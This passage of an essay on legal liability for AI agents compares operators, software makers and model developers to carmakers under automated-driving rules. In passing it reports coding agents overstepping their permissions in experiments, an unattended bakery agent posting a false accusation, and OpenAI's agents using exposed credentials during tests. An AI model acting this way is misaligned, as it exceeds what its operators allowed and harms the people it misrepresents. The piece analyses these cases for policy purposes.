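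It can also be hard to say which company corresponds to the carmaker. The matplotlib operator, for example, used models from several developers. A carmaker presents the authorities with one finished vehicle, but many people assemble an agent from parts whose makers have never dealt with each other.

Qu and colleagues' experiments with coding agents give reasons to hold both software makers and operators responsible. How often a model overstepped depended heavily on the product it ran in, which the software maker designs. Stating what the operator had consented to also made overstepping much rarer, and only the operator knows what that is. Neither result supports putting all the liability on the model developer.

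The car model is useful because it moves responsibility only for a particular feature used under particular conditions. A software maker that sells an agent to run a business's page unattended could likewise answer for its posts, as long as the customer kept the standard approvals and gave the agent a token limited to publishing. If the bakery owner turned off the approvals or told the agent to be blunt about competitors, she would become responsible for the posts again. British insurers can already limit what they pay a car owner who makes forbidden changes to the car's software.

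Hartley shouldn't have to wait while the owner and the software maker argue about the settings. Paying the victim before settling who is at fault would solve this. It works for cars because drivers must have insurance and repair bills are fairly easy to check, but an insurer would find it much harder to price a false accusation, and nobody currently requires a bakery to insure its agent. Compulsory insurance might be reasonable for companies that run thousands of agents, but for a bakery with one agent, it would probably cost more than it was worth.

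Some cases don't need a new rule. When OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials during its tests, there was no customer to share the blame. X's group is in much the same position with Grok's account, except that a user asks for each reply. The terms of service cover these cases least because they mostly deal with what customers do.
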